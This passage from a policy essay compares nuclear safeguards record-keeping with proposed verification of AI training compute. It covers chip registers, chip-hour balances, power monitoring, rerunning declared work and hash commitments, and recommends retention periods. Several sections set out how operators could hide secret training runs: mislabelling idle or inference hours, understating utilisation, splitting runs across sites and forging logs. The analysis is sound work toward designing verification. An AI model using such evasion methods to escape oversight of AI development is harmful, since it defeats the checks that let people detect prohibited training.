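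When material stays in one place for decades, the British rule lets operators destroy records sooner than Euratom's does. If the drum were still in the first plant's store in 2060, a British operator could have destroyed the 2026 measurements in 2056, while a Euratom operator would have to keep them until at least five years after the drum left. For measurements made on arrival, the two retention periods are equal if the drum stays exactly 25 years, and Euratom's is longer if it stays longer. The British rule therefore preserves records longer for fuel that passes through a factory in a few months, while Euratom's preserves them longer for old plutonium and waste.

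### What keeping records costs

Storage is a minor part of the cost of a longer retention period. The reactor and reprocessing records that North Korea handed over in 2008 covered more than 20 years in 18,822 pages. Scanned at 100 kilobytes a page, they would take up less than 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A modern plant with automatic instruments produces far more data, but disk space has also become very cheap.

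Keeping the files usable is harder. When the House of Lords considered the British amendments in June 2026, Earl Russell said that keeping computer records for 30 years was complicated because computers become obsolete, and asked whether the requirement was too much of a burden. The minister's reply, as given in Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), did not address this.

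In its guidance to inspectors, ONR expects operators to keep records secure, retrievable and readable for the whole statutory period, which is more than INFCIRC/153 requires. To do this, an operator has to move its files to new systems several times in 30 years and check each time that nothing has changed or gone missing. A plant that kept a database from 1996 without doing this might have trouble opening it today.

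In the same debate, Lord Moynihan put the cost of the amendments to business at about £200,000 to £300,000. This covers all the changes, including new design questionnaires unrelated to retention, and he did not say whether it was a yearly figure or a total. Russell mentioned more than 130 of the small facilities. Even if they, rather than the licensed sites, paid the whole £300,000, each would pay about £2,300 at most. That is modest, but so small an estimate seems unlikely to allow for three decades of file conversions.

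In the United States, by contrast, the regulations that implement the Paperwork Reduction Act require a federal agency to justify making people keep most kinds of record for more than three years. This probably explains why three-year periods are so common in American rules. The presumption against longer retention is sensible for routine paperwork, since most old records are never looked at again. It is a poor guide for nuclear accounts, because a few old records can matter a great deal and nobody knows in advance which ones.

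The event that starts the retention period also affects the cost. A fixed period from the date of the record is simple to apply, because the date is on the document and a computer can delete the document automatically. The Euratom rule requires the operator to know which batches each record relates to and when they left. That is easy for fuel assemblies with serial numbers but close to impossible for powder and solutions, so a bulk plant will probably keep all its records.

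After a plant closes, the British requirement becomes the longer one. If a fuel store ships its last assembly and closes in 2030, a Euratom operator can normally dispose of its records in 2035, but a British operator has to keep the last ones until 2060, by which time the company may no longer exist.

The extra years could have helped at the Tokai plant. When Japan revised the plant's accounts in 2003, the oldest records would have been 26 years old, so a 30-year rule would have preserved them all. Euratom's rule would have protected the records of the liquid waste, which was still in the tanks, but perhaps not those for plutonium that had left the site before 1998. The operator could have argued either way about the remaining records, since the waste still contained a little plutonium from many of those deliveries.

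A combined rule could require operators to keep a record for 30 years or until five years after the material has left, whichever is later. For most fuel this would add nothing to the British rule, because the fuel leaves well within 25 years. The extra work would fall mainly on operators with old plutonium or long-stored waste, who need the original measurements anyway to show what they are holding.

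## Can AI computing be balanced like nuclear material?

An old nuclear record is most useful when inspectors can use it in a material balance to check whether the total is still correct. For AI, inspectors could try to balance the physical chips or the time the chips spend working, which is gone once it has passed.

### Chips, training runs and chip-hours

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which several proposals use as a unit of computing capacity, can do about 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second in a 16-bit number format.

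An AI model consists largely of numbers called *weights*. Developers set them in a *training run*, in which thousands of chips work through the training data for weeks or months and adjust the weights a little at each step. The same chips can later run the finished model for users (*inference*), so inspectors can't tell from a chip's type whether it has been used for training or inference.

Rules on AI often set a threshold for the total number of operations in a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and gives its developer extra duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU relies on figures developers report and has no independent technical means of checking them.

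A *chip-hour* is one chip available or running for one hour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for turning a cloud customer's chip time into operations:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches. It is well below 100% in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour.

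### What operators would have to record

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed building the record-keeping into the chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a copy of the weights held in its memory and log a hash of them. The owner would keep a *training transcript*, containing the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model, until inspectors had examined it. The inspectors would choose chips at random, read the logged hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. They would then rerun short segments of the training on computers that both sides trusted, to check whether the transcript accounted for those weights.

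Shavit estimated that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching an owner of 100,000 H100s who performed twice the allowed limit of about 10^25 operations. But the scheme depends on transcripts being hard to fake, and researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier version of the rerunning test. Three years later, Ansari still rated this kind of proof as needing research.

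Later proposals rely less on any single mechanism. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. They expect that states could get round the technical layers until substantial further research is done.

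The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban most training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility. Under Article V, each state would submit a register of these chips, with their locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor the chips continuously. They could require operators to declare what the chips were working on, rerun some of that work, and measure the facility's power use. If these methods were not good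 enough, the chips would have to be switched off.

The draft contains deadlines for registers and notices, but its articles on training, chips and chip use don't specify how long records must be kept.

Ansari also rates how close such measures are to being usable:

| Source of evidence | What it could help establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Usable now |
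| Power readings | Roughly how busy a site was | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Counters on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research |
| Proof of training | What a particular run did | Needs research |

The billing records come from the cloud company's own systems, much as nuclear accounts come from the plant. They also leave out companies that own their chips and don't rent them out. The counters would be better evidence. H100s already have some, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

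### Counting the chips

Chips suit nuclear-style accounting well. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 9,400 chips, receives 1,000, ships 250 elsewhere and destroys 150. Its book inventory is then 10,000. If staff count 9,990, ten chips are missing, and measurement error can't be the reason. The calculation is the same as for the fuel store with its 48 assemblies.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how such accounts might work. States would report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of each advanced AI chip, and declare the machines that make the chips. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce the matching chips. By the sampling formula used for plutonium cans, if 500 of 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to request 46 to have a 90% chance of picking at least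 one missing chip. If only 16 were missing, they would need to request about 1,340.

An operator could try to explain a missing chip in several ways:

- **It was destroyed.** Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as a working one until officials had overseen its destruction and received a certificate. Baker suggests storing old chips until they are obsolete, so that a false certificate would be worth little.
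- **It was shipped yesterday.** Baker would make each site hold a chip for a minimum time before sending it on.
- **It is in another room.** Inspectors would watch the exits, so that staff could not move the same chips from room to room ahead of the count.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by choosing identifiers from the operator's list and looking for the matching chips, but this won't reveal extra chips. To find those, they have to count the chips in the server rooms and check the rest of the building for hidden ones.

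The opening inventory is harder. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips without any register of who owned them, so a state's first declaration would be hard to check, as South Africa's was. Inspectors could compare it with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. It would help that many of these records, unlike South Africa's production records, would be in other countries, and that few factories can make the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

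### Balancing the hours

An inspector who finds all 10,000 chips in place still doesn't know what they were used for last year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called *compute accounting*. The operator adds up the declared work that inspectors have verified and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a prohibited training run, the operator has shown that there wasn't one.

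Suppose the data centre has 10,000 H100s for a whole year of 8,760 hours:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 chips × 8,760 hours | 87.6 million |
| Running models for users | 60.0 million |
| Approved training runs | 12.0 million |
| Idle | 8.0 million |
| Under repair | 3.6 million |
| Total declared | 83.6 million |
| Unaccounted for | 4.0 million |

The missing 4 million chip-hours are about 4.6% of the total, or what 457 chips could do if they ran all year. At 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, they could have performed

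4,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5.8 × 10^24 operations

That is below a threshold of 10^25, but if the same number of hours goes missing the next year, the total of 1.15 × 10^25 exceeds it. Developers can save a partly trained model and continue later, so inspectors would have to add up the missing hours over several years, as nuclear inspectors do with material unaccounted for (MUF). An operator might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate.

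The compute balance is less like a nuclear balance than it looks in the table. At the end of the year, inspectors can measure the plutonium left in a reprocessing plant, but a data centre has no stock of unused hours to measure. Inspectors can calculate the 87.6 million hours from the number of chips and the calendar, but every other entry starts as the operator's statement about hours that have already passed.

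The balance is also less useful at bigger sites, as it is for large reprocessing plants. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. At a site with 10,000 chips, that is 7.9% of the chip-hours available in a year, and careful accounting might well detect the run. At a site with 100,000 chips it is 0.8%, and ordinary errors in the declared work could easily be larger.

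Several sites could also share a run, each with an innocent-looking gap in its own balance. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, of how a developer could have split the training of the language model BLOOM into 58 pieces. The training took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, so each piece would have taken about 10^22. To catch this, somebody has to combine the balances of different sites and owners.

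### False idle time

The 8 million idle hours are the easiest entry to falsify, because an idle chip produces nothing for an inspector to examine. If half of those hours went into secret training, the hidden total would be 8 million chip-hours, enough for 1.15 × 10^25 operations in a year.

Electricity records are the best check. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), an H100 at work uses about 1 kW, including its share of the server's other parts. The 4 million hours falsely reported as idle would therefore account for up to 4 million kWh, about 6% of what the declared work would use. Good electricity meters are accurate to 0.5% or better, so they would record the difference.

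It is hard to know how much power a site should have used, because some jobs use more than others. An operator could hide an extra 6% by exaggerating how much its real work needed. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think inspectors could reasonably estimate a site's operations from its energy use, but that this coarse method might reveal only large violations. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

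Hourly power readings would be a much stronger test than a yearly total. The operator would have to say when each group of chips was idle, and inspectors could check whether power use fell at those times. The IAEA tested the declared shutdowns of South Africa's enrichment plant in much the same way.

### Work under the wrong label

An operator could also record idle time accurately but label 4 million hours of secret training as running models for users. The balance would look the same, and the chips would be busy whenever they were recorded as busy.

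One way to test the label is to look at how the chips behaved. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. The users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough, because if the software wrongly flagged 5% of honest jobs, an operator who ran 10,000 of them would have to explain about 500 false alarms.

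Inspectors could instead rerun a sample of the declared work. In the example, one in 15 of the hours declared as serving users is false. If all the jobs were the same size, rerunning 34 of them at random would give a 90% chance of including a false one. This requires the operator to keep the inputs, model version and settings for every job, since it can't know which ones inspectors will choose. Some of those inputs are users' private conversations. Running the same model twice can also give slightly different results. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool the rerunning test is an unsolved problem.

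A physical restriction might be more reliable than either test. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so chips joined by slow cables could serve users but hardly train a large model. The restriction may not remain effective, however. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

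### How hard the chips were working

The 40% utilisation in the example is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| How the missing 4 million chip-hours were used | Operations |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 30% utilisation | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 1.4 × 10^25 |

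The last row is above the threshold in one year. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but usable for training. A cautious inspector would therefore assume the fastest format and high utilisation, but this would make many honest operators look suspicious.

Utilisation also affects how many chip-hours the declared work needs. Suppose the operator says its approved training runs reached 30% utilisation and so needed 12 million chip-hours. If they really reached 40%, they needed only 9 million. The other 3 million would be free for secret training and, together with the 4 million already missing, would be enough for just over 10^25 operations. Rerunning part of the approved training would show that it was genuine, but not how long it had taken, unless inspectors could time it on the same equipment. Baker and colleagues list another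 open problem, which is how to estimate the best utilisation the operator could have achieved, given a piece of work and a description of the computers.

Even honest operators may have trouble matching the computing they declare to the computing their chips performed. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations during training rather than store the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations in which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. If the operator had declared only the useful operations, there would be an apparent gap of 0.5 × 10^25, or half the threshold. A dishonest operator could also blame repeated calculations for a gap that came from secret training.

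A nuclear plant can estimate its measurement errors by repeating the measurements. AI chip utilisation depends partly on how skilful the operator's engineers are, and the operator has an incentive to make them seem less skilful.

### Chips outside the balance

These figures don't cover undeclared data centres. At 40% utilisation, a secret training run of 10^25 operations in one year would take about 800 H100s. The chips could all be in one building, or they could be split across 50 sites with 16 chips each, the largest cluster size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Spreading them out would slow training somewhat.

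Parshall proposes looking for such places with an electricity balance. The electricity entering a branch of the grid should equal the total on customers' meters, apart from small losses, so any remainder could be a hidden load. Utilities already search for stolen power this way. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 million kWh a year by the early 2010s, and the power company cut the theft by more than 80%.

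Including cooling, a site with 16 chips would draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American households. Parshall finds that few commercial buildings have such a steady load, so a site with its own meter would stand out, but one hidden behind the meter of a much larger business would not. In many scenarios, finding at least one site in such a network would take about as many physical inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, roughly 30,000 a year. The study leaves out sites that generate their own power.

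Large secret sites are much easier to find. Parshall estimates that a developer would need about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW to complete a run of 10^27 operations within two years, and satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW. Only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide such a facility.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Baker makes the most careful case that the analogy helps. Like AI inspectors, nuclear inspectors have to check equipment with both permitted and forbidden uses, protect commercial secrets and deal with governments that may be trying to deceive them. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, most of the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That is a large condition, because the preparation includes inventing secure and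 affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing the owner's secrets.

The number of inspectors needed also seems manageable. Shavit estimated that about 232 could monitor ten million chips for runs of around 10^25 operations, at a time when the IAEA had 280. Nuclear safeguards also offer a realistic standard for security. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector could find later.

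The strongest objection, made in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), is that inspectors visiting a data centre afterwards would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted calculations from prohibited ones. Baker likewise sees no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling, such as the IAEA's swipes of surfaces in North Korea. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* therefore favours technology that monitors calculations as they happen and, ideally, stops the prohibited ones.

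A violation discovered late is also harder to remedy with AI than with nuclear material. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, because it is in one place at a time. Once a developer has trained a model in secret, anyone with access to the weights can copy them, so finding the missing chip-hours a year later would expose the violation without undoing it.

The threshold is also less stable than a significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium can do the same damage today as in the 1970s, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Parshall uses a threefold improvement per year as the current rate. At that rate, the 5.8 × 10^24 operations missing from the example could train a model as capable as one that needed 10^25 operations about six months earlier. An inspector who accepted the gap because it was below the threshold might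 have to re-examine it when the threshold came down, using whatever records the operator still had.

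## How long should AI compute records be kept?

To explain chip-hours that went missing several years ago, an operator would need the job logs, power readings and saved copies of models behind its declarations. Current laws and treaty proposals barely address how long operators would have to keep these records.

### What proposals and laws require

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets no retention period in its articles on training, chips, inspections and disputes, though it does set other deadlines. States would have 120 days to submit their first chip register and five days to answer another party's question. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for such an answer, and the drafters halved it because AI developments can spread quickly. In Shavit's scheme, the owner keeps each training transcript until inspectors have examined it, rather than for a fixed period.

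Baker and colleagues come closest to naming a period. They suggest that operators might store training data and users' prompts for "perhaps days", especially if inspectors find no discrepancies. They are concerned about confidentiality because the data could include medical records or classified intelligence. Some AI companies already let customers choose to have nothing stored. Brief storage is one of five options they list for reducing the risk, and it covers the contents of jobs, not the logs of which chips ran them.

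Laws on keeping AI records mostly cover documents and logs. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, and automatically generated logs for at least six months. Neither rule requires them to keep the model's weights or the exact version available.

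The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to setting a retention period for compute records. According to the law firm Freshfields, companies that follow the code keep their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, including the computing resources used in training and the energy used in training and inference. A company would therefore keep its declared total of, say, 2 × 10^25 operations for ten years, but perhaps not the logs that could be used to check it. The IAEA is in much the same position when it still has a state's report but the plant has destroyed its records.

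American rules on frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, tie the retention period to how long a model is deployed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and to keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same rule. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

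The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same formula. A revised version is now one of three frontier AI bills before Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The formula goes back at least to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which applied it to safety protocols. The state's governor vetoed that act in 2024. In each of these texts the formula covers documents about safety, so a developer could follow it and still delete every record of what its chips had done.

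### Nuclear rules that carry over easily

The IAEA keeps its own copies of states' reports, and an AI verifier could do the same with chip registers. Scher and colleagues propose that states update their registers at least every 90 days, and that the treaty's technical body pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If each chip's entry takes 200 bytes, five years of quarterly registers for 10,000 chips would take up about 40 MB, so the verifier would not need to delete them to save space. Inspectors could then look up when a serial number disappeared from the register or changed sites, even if the operator had lost its own records.

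An AI agreement could also improve on INFCIRC/153 by requiring that old files stay readable, which INFCIRC/153 doesn't require of plants. Scher and colleagues point to the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Each side also had to supply any playback equipment and formatting information the other needed to interpret the data.

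Proposals for verifying AI compute also include a right to examine records on site. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read the logs of monitoring devices in the data centre under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors review training code and data but not remove data or storage devices. The U.S. House of Representatives bill and the Illinois General Assembly text go further by letting developers restrict what auditors copy, or even what notes they take.

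AI records are harder to read on site, though. An inspector can check a fuel store's ledger by eye, but needs a trusted computer to examine a terabyte of weights. Inspectors who leave without a copy also have to trust that the operator will show them the same file next time.

### Nuclear rules that need changing

A fixed minimum in years could apply to compute records, but the right number depends on how quickly they lose their value. At the threefold yearly improvement in efficiency that Parshall assumes, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 4 × 10^22 in five years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could do that in about 74 days. By then, proof that someone had secretly trained such a model in 2026 would do little to keep it out of circulation, because many others could train one. Plutonium stolen in 2026 would be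 as dangerous in 2031 as on the day of the theft. (The treaty draft would also restrict research on efficiency, so under it old records might stay relevant for longer.)

Euratom's rule of keeping records until five years after the material leaves works for chips. An operator could keep each chip's custody records until a few years after officials certify its destruction. The rule doesn't work for chip-hours, because an hour of computing is over by the time the operator records it. The model may remain, though, so the retention period for training records could depend on how long the developer has the model.

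The American formula works similarly for audit reports, but the phrase "a frontier model" is ambiguous. It could mean the model in use at the time of the audit or any frontier model the developer has, much as Euratom's "the nuclear materials" could mean one batch or the whole plant's stock. The broader reading seems more natural here because the audit covers the company's safety practices rather than one model. Under that reading, a developer that always had a frontier model on the market could never discard a report.

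The choice of starting event can change how long records must be kept by several years, as the EU code shows. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal from the market, but the final code counts them from its launch. For a model launched in August 2026 and withdrawn in August 2032, the draft would have required the documentation to be kept until 2042, while the final code requires it to be kept until 2036.

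A retention period that starts when a model is launched or withdrawn would never start for a secret model. Job logs and power readings are the records most likely to expose a secret run, so their retention period should start on the date each record is made.

Operators would also have to keep source data, as nuclear plants do, though the data would be different. To repeat a job exactly, inspectors need more than the model and its inputs. Baker and colleagues list other things that can change the result, including the random numbers the program uses, the other requests processed in the same batch, and the order in which the chips add numbers. An operator would have to record the random seeds and the batches, and either control how the chips do the arithmetic or keep the original software. It might also need the original hardware. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only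 a few years, so an inspector who wanted to rerun a 2027 job in 2037 might not find a working machine of the right type.

Summary statistics are a poor substitute for saved copies of the model. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested ways to detect fabricated training records. When a forger replayed statistics from genuine training, none of their statistical detectors could tell the fake from an honest run. The researchers could catch it by restarting the training from a saved copy and checking whether a short segment led to the next saved copy. They also note that retraining the whole model can't replace a lost record, because two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different weights. Their networks had at most 500,000 weights, a tiny fraction of a large language model's, so it is unclear how well the method would work on models that large.

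### Why a lost log is hard to replace

Nuclear inspectors could often check records against physical evidence. Isotopes in North Korea's gloveboxes contradicted its account of a single reprocessing campaign, and at Tokai much of the missing plutonium was still in the waste tanks. Of the features of nuclear safeguards, this physical check carries over least well to AI compute. A chip used for a prohibited training run in March looks the same in April as one that served users, because new work has overwritten its memory and the heat has dispersed.

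Baker and colleagues note that when the IAEA has an ambiguous finding, it commonly responds by establishing the plant's physical inventory again. That is slow and expensive, but it produces new evidence. An AI inspector can count the chips again but can't go back and measure how many hours they were used.

Every other rule on records is weaker for AI compute because inspectors have less physical evidence to check the records against. A false nuclear ledger has to agree with the material, which inspectors may later measure in ways the forger did not foresee, while false job logs mostly have to agree with other logs, many of which the same company keeps. A longer retention period preserves a consistent forgery as well as an honest record. If the logs are lost, inspectors may have no way to work out what the chips did.

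Records held by other companies are therefore especially valuable. The electricity supplier has meter readings, the chip manufacturer has sales records, and customers who rent chips have their bills. An agreement could require all of them to keep these records. Britain, by contrast, exempted nuclear brokers from such a requirement, on the grounds that the operators' records were enough.

Employees can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. They suggest asking staff to check declarations about their own work in a room where the employer can't see their screens. An engineer might well remember which project had the chips for three months, though probably not how many chip-hours it used. But a state could limit secret work to a few loyal people.

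### What surviving weights can show

Model weights are the closest thing to a physical residue that AI training leaves. If inspectors find a capable model that matches no declared training run, the declarations are probably incomplete.

It is harder to tell from the weights how much computing went into them. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each *token*, a word or part of a word in the training data. Suppose inspectors find a model with 70 billion weights:

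| Training data | Estimated operations | Size of the weights at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 | 140 GB |
| 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 140 GB |

The draft treaty would allow the smaller training run with approval, but the larger one would use six times the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. Both runs would produce model files of the same size, so inspectors could not tell the runs apart by file size. They could test the model's performance, which should improve with more training data, but a developer with better methods could get the same performance with less computing.

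Inspectors could also test what the model has memorised, a method included in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A model that can complete obscure passages from a dataset was probably trained on it, so if the developer declared a different dataset, the declaration is doubtful. Copies of the model saved at several stages of training would be more useful than the final weights alone, because inspectors could check whether the model learned the data in the declared order.

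Weights are also much easier to get rid of than reprocessing waste. A developer can delete them in minutes, or copy them to another country and delete the originals. If a secret run fails, the developer has little reason to keep its weights. Finding no undeclared weights is therefore only weak evidence of compliance, although finding some is strong evidence of a violation.

### Fingerprints lodged at the time

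A *cryptographic commitment* would make it much harder to rewrite records later. The operator calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of each record and sends it to the verifier straight away, but keeps the record itself. Years later, an inspector asks for the record, recalculates its hash and checks that it matches the one the operator sent. Researchers published a hash of this kind for the data file from Norway's JEEP II reactor.

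Timing matters because a hash can't reveal changes made before the operator calculated it. If an operator must send each hash within an hour, it has only that hour to forge the record, and must do so without knowing what inspectors will ask about later.

A hash commitment shows that a record once existed, but it can't restore a deleted record, because nobody can reconstruct a terabyte of weights from a 32-byte hash. A verifier with a list of hashes could ask for the matching records and count how many are missing. The IAEA has no comparable way to notice that a laboratory sheet is missing.

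A commitment also doesn't guarantee that the record was accurate when it was made. If the operator logs secret training as idle time and submits the hash of that log, the hash will still match. To prevent this, the log would have to come from a chip or sensor that the operator can't tamper with, and such devices still need a lot of development.

If a record has only a few possible values, such as "idle" or "busy", anyone with its hash could hash each value and see which one matches. The operator should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keep that number for as long as the record.

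An operator can also combine many hashes in a *Merkle tree* by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash is left. That hash, called the root, commits the operator to every record in the tree. With 10,000 chips, the tree has 14 levels, so the operator can prove that one chip's record was included by supplying 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

Nguyen and colleagues use such trees to reduce how much a developer has to store. The developer commits to all the saved copies from one pass through the training data. A random number generated after the commitment then determines which segments inspectors will rerun. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. In the researchers' tests, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would have to commit more than once per pass.

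If a fraction *s* of the segments is fabricated and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of catching the forgery is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For a year of hourly segments with 5% fabricated, checking 88 of the 8,760 gives a chance of about 99%. But the formula assumes that the developer doesn't learn which segments will be checked until it has committed the whole run. A developer that deletes copies during the run has to learn this earlier. If the total number of checks is fixed, the developer will know when the last one has passed and can cheat after that. One remedy would be not to fix the total in advance.

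For a site with 10,000 chips, the amount of storage depends enormously on what the operator and the verifier keep:

| Kept for each year of operation | Size |
|---|---|
| One Merkle root per hour for the whole site | 280 kB |
| One 32-byte hash per chip-hour | 2.8 GB |
| Copies of a one-terabyte model from the start and end of 88 hours | Up to 176 TB |
| A copy of the same model every hour | 8.8 petabytes (8,760 TB) |

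A century of hashes for every chip-hour would fit on one ordinary hard disk, so storage is a less realistic worry than forgery. Someone may learn to make a forged record with the same hash as the original, which would make old commitments worthless. Hashim and colleagues reported in December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not mention hash functions, but it would still be prudent to use two unrelated ones from the start and have operators hash their records again with a newer one while the old ones are still secure.

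### The case for keeping records longer

Violations can take years to come to light. An employee may speak up only after leaving the company or the country, and a discrepancy over Iran's experiments from the 1990s resurfaced in 2022, when Iran dissolved the leftover material. Even if a secretly trained model had been copied many times by then, which no log could undo, the logs could still show who was responsible, whether the same project had produced other models, and how far to trust the state's other declarations.

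Small discrepancies also add up. At the data centre with 4 million missing chip-hours a year, the total gap exceeds 10^25 operations only in the second year. If the operator has deleted the first year's logs by then, it can't explain half of the gap, even if the explanation is innocent. There is less reason to keep records for ten years, because efficiency improves so quickly that a run spread over that long would be badly out of date before it finished. Inspectors probably need records that cover the length of a plausible stop-and-start run, perhaps three to five years.

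Deterrence is a better argument for keeping records longer. Inspectors can't yet reliably detect code and data designed to fool a test that reruns the computation, but they may be able to in five years. An operator who has lodged hashes of the records and must keep the originals can't be sure that a forgery good enough to pass now will still pass later. But the operator could delete the records and accept the penalty, so an agreement would have to punish an unexplained gap almost as severely as the violation it might conceal. That would be hard on an honest operator whose disks had failed.

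### The case for deleting them sooner

A secretly trained model could do harm within days or weeks, so it makes sense to spend most of the effort on monitoring chips as they run. The same urgency is a reason to check records quickly, but it doesn't justify destroying them afterwards.

Privacy and trade secrets are a stronger reason not to keep everything. A full archive would contain users' conversations, training data and the methods a company most wants to hide from competitors. Baker and colleagues suggest letting customers store their own data, keeping it in their own country, or having the verifier pick a small sample by its hashes so that the operator can delete the rest. Each option leaves gaps. For instance, a customer who colludes with the operator can delete the data, and a sample drawn in advance may not include a conversation an inspector later wants to see.

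Theft is a more serious risk than with nuclear records, because anyone who steals a saved copy of the weights has the model itself, not just a record of it. An operator that keeps hourly copies for a year has 8,760 versions to protect. It could encrypt them and split the key with the verifier so that neither could open the archive alone, much as Iran and the IAEA both put their seals on the stored camera data. But either side could then make the archive unreadable by destroying its half of the key.

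Although the records can be large, storing them would cost little compared with the computing itself. Baker and colleagues use a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, at which a year of hourly copies would need about $394,000 worth of drives, not counting spares. Renting 10,000 H100s for the same year, at their figure of $2 an hour each, would cost about $175 million. They estimate that storing users' data for a month adds roughly 0.01% to the cost of processing it. By the same method, storing it for five years would add about 1%. Ansari notes that cloud companies already collect chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing and other business purposes, so a longer retention period would mostly require them not to delete those records.

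### Different periods for different records

These arguments don't point to one number, because the sensitive records are mostly the large ones and the small ones are fairly harmless. A reasonable scheme might look like this:

| Record | Possible retention period |
|---|---|
| Chip registers and hashes, held by the verifier | Indefinitely |
| Job logs and power readings | Ten years from the date of the record |
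| Training code, settings and the sampled copies of a declared model | As long as the developer has the model or one built from it, plus five years |
| Other saved copies | Until the verifier has drawn its sample |
| Users' prompts | Days or weeks, with a small sample kept until inspectors have checked it |

Keeping job logs for three to five years would probably be enough for most uses. But keeping them for ten would cost little more, since a year's logs for 10,000 chips would take up only about 32 TB even if every chip logged 100 bytes a second. Ten years would also roughly match the EU code, so the logs would not be deleted many years before the declared totals they support.

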